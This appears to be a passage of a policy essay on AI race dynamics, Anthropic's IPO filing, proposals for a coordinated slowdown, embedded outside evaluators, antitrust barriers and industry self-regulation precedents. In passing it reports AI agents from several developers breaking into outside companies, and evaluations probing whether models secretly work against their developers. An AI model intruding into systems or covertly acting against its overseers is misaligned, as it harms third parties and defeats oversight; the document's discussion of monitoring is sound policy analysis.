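Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, not the models available then. This is consistent, but it leaves each developer to judge when its own model has reached that point, and a developer under pressure to release has a reason to decide that it hasn't.

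Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but it restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). In late October, Mowshowitz wrote that Argon was still in its evaluation period. Companies prepare such announcements long in advance, so we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI's decision affected Google's.

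### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic's prospectus is more reliable than a statement of good intentions because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

In a draft IPO filing reviewed by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Anthropic said that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that it could not stay at the frontier without steady, overlapping releases. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The company also warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors.

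These statements help explain why a developer would rather not delay a release alone. Suppose it earns $700 million a week from its current model. A new model would raise this to $1 billion until a rival releases something better 26 weeks later, when revenue would fall back to $700 million. If the developer delays its new model by six weeks and the rival does not, it loses six weeks of the extra $300 million, or $1.8 billion. If the rival also delays by six weeks, the developer still gets 26 weeks of extra revenue, and the main loss is that they start six weeks later.

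Business from customers who value care could make up for the $1.8 billion, and Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. But it also said that the returns on its safety work are unclear, and it did not disclose in the prospectus how much it spends on that work. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Some safety work needs little computing power, so we can't tell from this figure whether the company does enough.

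The filing also points to a weakness in reputation as an incentive. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes it as warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and sweeping regulation. If people blame the whole industry for one company's failure, a careful developer shares the damage from a rival's carelessness. It then gets less of an advantage from being careful, and has a reason to want its rivals restrained too.

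Mowshowitz, who read the public version in October, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. That plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to approach recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all.

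Lawyers list almost everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so a warning that safety measures could slow the company is not evidence that they have. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. The six-week delay, about a month later, was a bigger sacrifice than the filing, as he read it, would have suggested.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that delay, WSOC-TV reports. In September, by contrast, AI companies' shares had fallen sharply after he asked the whole industry to slow down, according to Dagens PS. Many things move share prices on a single day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, it is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always force a developer to hurry.

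### How leading by example is supposed to work

Amodei expects one developer's restraint to spread through the race to the top, which he explains mainly in terms of recruiting. He wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When recruits accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

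This is a market incentive that doesn't depend on users being able to judge an agent. A researcher choosing between two employers can find out far more about their safety work than a customer can, and developers compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that a candidate might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. The rejected company would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

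Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had already reported Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so building safe AI also brings commercial success. This kind of demand gives developers a much stronger reason to protect their customers than to protect third parties.

### What made practices spread

The clearest recent example of one developer copying another is the commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic made this commitment on 12 September, and within four days Altman had said that OpenAI would take a similar approach. OpenAI had barely had time to lose customers or recruits over the matter, though it may have feared losing them. Public pressure after a summer of incidents probably mattered more. By the end of the month, the accord signed at the White House recommended similar steps for the industry.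 The limits on evaluators' access show that developers have found the commitment harder to keep than to copy.

Developers also began to admit that their models had broken into other organisations. KTVU lists OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's case dates from 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

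Published safety policies spread partly because laws required them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53, a California AI safety law, separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer may give the government one document and work from another. He values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish, because they often contain embarrassing admissions, but he doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from writing an empty one. A law can bind developers whom recruits and journalists would not persuade, but their reports may reveal less than the voluntary ones did.

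### Whether the example speeds up the race

Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company influences its rivals more if it leads the field, but leading also makes the field move faster. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead many times.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy may do more harm than good. In his view, the company is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead a race to the top. Other developers then copy both its precautions and its speed. If the precautions are inadequate, as he believes, they don't justify the faster race. He adds that Anthropic need not be first, since Amodei accepts that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully.

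Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic's example reduces the danger from rivals' models more than the competition it creates increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. If its example led rivals to take precautions that cut the danger by a quarter, but competition made them hurry enough to raise it by half, the danger would be 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13 times the original. If competition raised it by only a fifth, the danger would fall to 0.9 times the original. Amodei could cite embedded evaluators as evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz could cite Opus 5.5 as evidence of competitive pressure, since Dagens PS reports that Anthropic released it to answer OpenAI's success with GPT-6 Astra.

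Amodei could answer that the other developers would race anyway. Several companies are only months apart, so if one dropped out, the pace might change very little. But every developer could use the same reasoning to say that its own speed makes no difference.

### What each side would need to see

Developers held back without an agreement in 2026, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Most of them acted after an incident or because they feared what a model could do, and most of the known delays lasted weeks or months. They also acted while the government was restricting models. When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, officials had already made the company delay one release, so fear of another intervention may explain some of its caution.

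Publicity may also explain some of this restraint. Grande (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their own pauses when they asked on 30 November for tighter rules. The computer scientist Wendy Hall had earlier suggested that part of the industry's alarm could be marketing by companies about to sell shares, according to Dagens PS. If she is right, that gives the market argument some support, because a company that delays a model to impress investors is responding to a market incentive. But that incentive rewards delays that people hear about, whether or not they prevent harm.

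Better evidence for Zuckerberg would be:

- a developer holding back a profitable model that mainly endangers strangers, when no incident or regulator has pushed it to
- customers and staff moving to that developer from less careful rivals
- the least careful of the leading developers doing the same.

Amodei's view that restraint must be coordinated would gain support from:

- a developer abandoning a precaution it had called necessary because a rival was about to overtake it
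- customers and investors leaving a developer during a long delay
- developers holding back for longer once they could verify that their rivals were doing so too.

Anthropic's delay is an early test. Amodei said he would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. If a rival pulls ahead and Anthropic still waits until the work is finished, that will support Zuckerberg's view. If Anthropic instead starts training with the work unfinished, that will support Amodei's warning about competition. Outsiders will know which happened only if someone independent can check the work.

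## The case for a coordinated slowdown, and the objections to it

The people who want developers to slow down together also rely on premises, and these need the same testing as Zuckerberg's. There are four.

1. Safety work needs more time than the current pace of progress leaves.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses its lead without slowing the field.
3. Outsiders can check whether developers are keeping to a joint limit.
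4. The limit does more good than harm.

Developers would need a joint limit only if one developer's delay could not slow the whole field. They would also need a way to check compliance, because otherwise careless developers would ignore the limit and overtake the careful ones who kept to it.

### What the advocates propose

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, the employees petitioned for an international framework. In September, Amodei proposed three steps, starting with embedded evaluators at every leading developer. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other two steps require the consent of others.

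On 30 November he outlined a law with five parts, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarise:

1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
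3. Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, an authorised body could extend the wait considerably.
5. The authorities could stop a developer from training or running a model if its capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

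OpenAI also asked for tighter rules that day, though Common Dreams considers Amodei's proposal more detailed and more explicit about limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. A pause would stop anyone from training a more capable model until somebody lifted the ban, while his plan would let developers keep training them for as long as their safeguards kept up. In practice, this difference could disappear, because the fifth part of his law would permanently stop a developer whose safeguards never caught up.

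### Whether safety work is short of time

The best public evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks this autumn studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

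Anthropic had not released some of the models behind this estimate. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The pace of progress only doubled, so they were probably exaggerating, or else higher productivity speeds up progress much less than one would expect.

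Faster progress does not prove that safety work has fallen behind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Suppose researchers need two years to learn how to make a new kind of agent safe, and developers need three years to build it. If AI doubles the developers' pace, they will build the agent in 18 months, six months before the safety research is finished. But if AI also doubles the pace of the safety research, the researchers will finish in one year, six months before the agent is built. The premise therefore requires AI to speed up capability work more than safety work.

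That seems likely for some kinds of safety work. Agents do best at tasks with a clear measure of success, and finding out whether a model is hiding its aims doesn't have one. Hospitals also have to repair their software and legislatures have to pass laws, and a better model may not speed up either much. It is less clear for other kinds of safety work, such as searching a program for security flaws, which agents already do well.

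A slowdown also helps only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. He believes researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A sceptic could respond that if researchers could not study deceptive agents until developers had built some, they may also be unable to see the dangers of the next generation until developers build it. The reply is that researchers have not finished studying the present generation, and several of its agents have broken into outside companies.

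### Whether a developer can simply wait

Zuckerberg responds that a developer worried about its own pace can wait, as he says Meta did with Muse. He is right about the danger from that developer's own agents, because a model that Anthropic hasn't trained, for example, can't break into anyone's computers. But Anthropic's delay doesn't make OpenAI's or Google's agents safer.

A developer that pauses alone can slightly delay the arrival of the most capable models. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for a year. The rival will take first place and reach the leader's next milestone three months later than the leader would have. A single developer can therefore delay the frontier by at most about the length of its lead, unless its rivals choose to slow down too. Because the leading American developers are so close together, the premise that a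 lone delay does not slow the field is only slightly too strong.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that a pause by one developer alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving anyone else time to deliberate. Anthropic also feared that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This belief suits the interests of whichever developer is in the lead. Felstead notes that each developer may consider itself more careful than its competitors and therefore decide to keep going.

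Felstead also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. He says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Developers may also have disagreed with the letter, as Amodei did, so it is weak evidence that concern about rivals held them back. Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do is better evidence, because it comes from a developer that says it wants to slow down and names the obstacle.

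### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer that agrees to a joint limit will want to know that its rivals are keeping to it, but they are unlikely to share their training data or plans. An evaluator embedded in a company could inspect these and tell the other developers only whether the company had kept its promise. To check a 90-day wait, for example, the evaluator would need to know when training ended and which models the company's researchers had used since. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks.

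Anthropic gave METR this access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three access levels need its approval to publish.

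OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and may set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice.
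- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth organisation.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not to leave out a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

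METR's study of Anthropic's pace shows what such access can achieve, although Anthropic arranged the study separately, before it arranged for embedded evaluators. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which no customer or journalist could have discovered from outside.

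The study also shows how hard it will be to convince anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he replied that explaining the speedup would show rivals how to go faster.

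McCandlish has a point, because publishing those details could undo part of the slowdown they were meant to verify. Rivals don't need the details if they trust the evaluator. But a developer deciding whether to give up billions of dollars might not trust an evaluator that its competitor had chosen. It would help if a government, or the developers jointly, appointed the evaluators, and if the same people could inspect every company.

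The review team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He added that a large bank has whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's staff would struggle just to read everything Anthropic's employees produce. Six people could probably verify a waiting period by checking dates and records. Confirming that safeguards had improved enough for the next model would be much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

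Bank supervisors can also call on a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can publish that a developer has broken a commitment, but it can't make the developer comply.

### China

Evaluators in San Francisco can't report on what happens in a Chinese data centre. Anthropic's own condition for a worldwide pause was that developers in several countries stop under the same terms and each verify that the others have stopped. A government that wanted to cheat could refuse foreign inspectors, or admit them to one site and train its models at another. Amodei takes the difficulty of checking seriously and proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". He has also welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed with China in September, but a hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

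His plan therefore relies more on the American lead than on Chinese consent. According to InfoCom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres and make it harder for Chinese developers to copy American models. He argues that a more secure lead would give American companies room to be careful.

How long American developers can slow down without losing their lead depends on its size. Suppose Chinese developers are one year behind and both sides progress at the same speed. If American developers slow to half that speed, China will catch up in two years. If export controls also slow Chinese developers by a quarter, catching up will take four years. These figures assume that Chinese developers do not depend on American progress. The more they copy American models, the more an American slowdown will slow them too, and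 the longer the lead will last.

President Trump and David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI, both cite the race with China as a reason for lighter rules. Sacks said of one plan for testing models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Their objection is strong against a long American pause that China doesn't join, but much weaker against a wait of 60 to 90 days, unless China is only a few months behind.

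Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a full pause if every country joined. The answer would separate two of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause: fear of China, which is a reason not to pause alone, and the benefits of AI, which count against any pause.

Export controls can't recall models that are already public. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Sacks mentioned two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, that had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A limit on the leading developers would slow the arrival of new capabilities, but nobody can slow what people do with a model's weights once they are published.

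### What the delay would cost

Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, delay will lead to more deaths. Suppose new treatments developed with more capable AI would save a million people a year. A slowdown that postponed them by six months would then result in 500,000 deaths. If it also reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save a million lives on average and be worth it. If it reduced that chance by only 0.01 points, it would save 100,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay would take.

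Nobody knows any of these numbers. The example mainly shows how small a reduction in risk would justify a delay of a few months, for someone who thinks AI could cause a disaster on that scale. Anyone who rules out such a disaster will see only the harm from the delay. Amodei's version would also do less harm than the example suggests, because medical researchers could go on using existing models, and laboratory work and trials take years no matter which model they use.

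A slowdown may also fail to improve safety, because it helps only if developers use the time for safety work, and a company could use a 90-day wait to prepare its next training run. The last part of Amodei's proposed law guards against this by making further progress depend on better safeguards rather than on a fixed waiting period.

### Rules that favour the companies asking for them

Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body to test and approve models, which he said Amodei and Hassabis supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said that comparable approvals of drugs and aircraft take years.

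The economic part of this objection is sound. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they will take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $100 million. Expensive rules can therefore remove competitors who have done nothing dangerous, and customers will pay more as a result. A queue for approval does the same damage, since a startup may run out of money while it waits.

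A law can avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models. Amodei's waiting period is for models well ahead of existing ones, so a startup catching up with the leaders might never have to wait. It would hold back whichever developer was in front, which in late 2026 was probably Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to entrench Anthropic's lead.

Other parts of Amodei's plan suit Anthropic better. He wants stronger measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Sacks said that branding Chinese open models as stolen property would deter Americans from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Amodei says he wants to keep China behind, but the same measures would protect Anthropic from cheaper products. Sacks is an investor, so he may also benefit from light regulation.

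A proposal can be good for both the public and the company that makes it, so a company's self-interest doesn't settle whether its proposal is good. But it is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules. Noah (2026) takes this view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Noah thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design that regulation.

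Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but judged Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that federal law should leave states free to go further, and that winning support for the five parts of his plan will be one of his priorities. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested that someone write the bill Amodei describes so that the company has to support or oppose it publicly.

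### Critics who find the proposals too weak

Some critics think Amodei's plan would slow AI far too little. Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the safety organisation CivAI, said that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. For example, if the plan's waiting period were the only limit, AI systems could still help build about six new generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Training also takes time, so the real number would be lower, but the wait alone would not prevent rapid self-improvement. Much would depend on whether the authorities were willing to extend the wait, or to block training when safeguards fell behind.

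Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They expect an official test to let dangerous models through, and fear that companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Sacks also worries about capture, but he expects such a test to keep safe models off the market, and a poor test could make both mistakes.

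Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would stop advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A temporary stop is easier to verify than pacing, because an inspector can more easily tell whether a large training run is happening than whether safeguards are good enough. But a stop would also forgo far more benefits, and if China carried on, it would shrink the American lead faster than pacing would.

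### Why competition law gets in the way

If five carmakers agreed to make fewer cars, each could charge buyers more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act therefore prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. But they condemn certain agreements, typically including those to limit output, without hearing the reasons for them. A promise among AI developers not to train or release new models might count as an agreement to limit output.

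The legal risk of a coordinated slowdown depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but its rivals can't count on it to stop. If all the developers sign a contract to stop, a court may automatically rule it illegal. An arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

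Whatever would make a pause reliable would also help prove that developers had an agreement. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would all be evidence against them.

Developers who agreed to slow down might hope that a judge would accept safety as an excuse. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, since Congress had decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court could be more sympathetic to developers facing a catastrophic risk that would fall mostly on strangers. But if the defence failed, plaintiffs could recover three times their losses, so a $1 billion overcharge could leave the developers owing $3 billion. Customers could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue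 even if the federal government had promised not to.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants the new guidance to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. This would reassure developers, though it would not bind the states. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

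Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue for structuring safety talks without one. Their suspicion is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss how long to delay their next models could easily go on to discuss prices for their current ones. Outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from one meant to keep prices up.

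A law that bound every leading developer would avoid the problem. Felstead points out that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption or private agreement. Congress, rather than the companies, would set the limit, which also answers part of the concern about collusion. But Congress would have to pass the law, which Felstead considered the least likely solution in the near term.

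### The White House accord and Congress

The White House accord of 29 September commits the companies that signed it to outside audits or evaluations, but not to slowing down.

The accord has had some effect, however. In November, OpenAI presented its four agreements as fulfilling it. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-like access. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, a modest joint standard may have let it avoid a more demanding commitment of its own. Anthropic mentioned both the accord and its own commitment when it announced METR's access, so it is hard to say how much the accord added.

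InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could be enough to put the public at risk. The warning applies equally to a voluntary slowdown, and it is his main reason for wanting a law.

The AI Futures Project believes that the American government could require companies to pace themselves today, with "essentially no further preparation". A reader of its blog objected that no law allows this. The government did delay several models in 2026, partly through export controls, so it has some power over AI companies. But delaying a release is different from controlling how fast a company trains its next model, and a company could challenge the order in court.

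Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill but may face resistance from the White House. Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Unless Trump changes his mind, supporters of a binding limit would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

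## How safety agreements between competitors have worked in other industries

Unless Congress passes a binding limit, developers who want to slow down together will have to make and keep their own agreement. American chemical companies, nuclear operators and biologists have all made safety agreements, with very different results.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call it the deadliest industrial accident on record. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled realising that however well his own company did, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt."

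In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 practices but did not require specific results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and a board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

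King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants at some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type.

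By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members in 1990. Over the next six years they improved no faster, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test could draw only on companies that joined or left after 1990. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress while improving no faster than non-members.

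King and Lenox's explanation is that careless companies joined because membership made them look like careful ones. Outsiders had the same difficulty telling the two apart that Akerlof's buyers had telling good cars from bad ones. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that members did no better than non-members. Many members had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirtier companies to join afterwards. Members also tended to be large and well known, so some may have joined because they had the most to lose from another disaster like Bhopal. They may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

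Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

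The difference between accidents and pollution may be partly due to who is harmed. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a company that learns from other members how to prevent one has a strong incentive to do so. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this is right, the agreement helped companies do what was already in their interest but did much less to protect third parties.

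### What outside certification changed

Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members were keeping their promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. According to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), only about 19 answered all nine. From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed members' practices, but when the group repeated its experiment in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

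From 2005 the association required independent certification, which critics had long asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

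In the earlier version of their study, Li and colleagues suggested that certification made no difference to accidents because every plant already had a selfish reason to prevent them. That can't explain the result for pollution. A more likely explanation is that certifiers checked how a company managed its environmental work, and a company can have excellent procedures and still emit as much as before.

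These results are hard to reconcile with the expectation that embedded evaluators will make a voluntary agreement work. They are also hard to reconcile with a claim King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from a federal report, that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Responsible Care did help with the problem that had brought the companies together, which was that one company's accident lowered the value of the others. Barnett and King measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal, the loss rose to 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. It became negligible once Responsible Care began.

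The improvement came from milder reactions to accidents at member companies. Barnett and King think members had reassured people by being more open, for example by giving thousands of plant tours. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors may have been right to worry less. But members were not cleaning up any faster than non-members, and because they were now less exposed to each other's failures, they had less reason to press each other to do so.

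### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American nuclear industry then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a panel set up by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Nuclear operators had good reason to fear each other's accidents. People frightened by one reactor were unlikely to care who owned the next one, and every operator needed permission from the same government. After Three Mile Island, investors marked down electrical utilities in general. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the title of the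 best-known book on the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), echoes his remark.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) regularly sends teams to evaluate every plant. It also accredits training, analyses accidents and near misses, and helps struggling plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO rates each plant and shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that a failure there could close their own plants.

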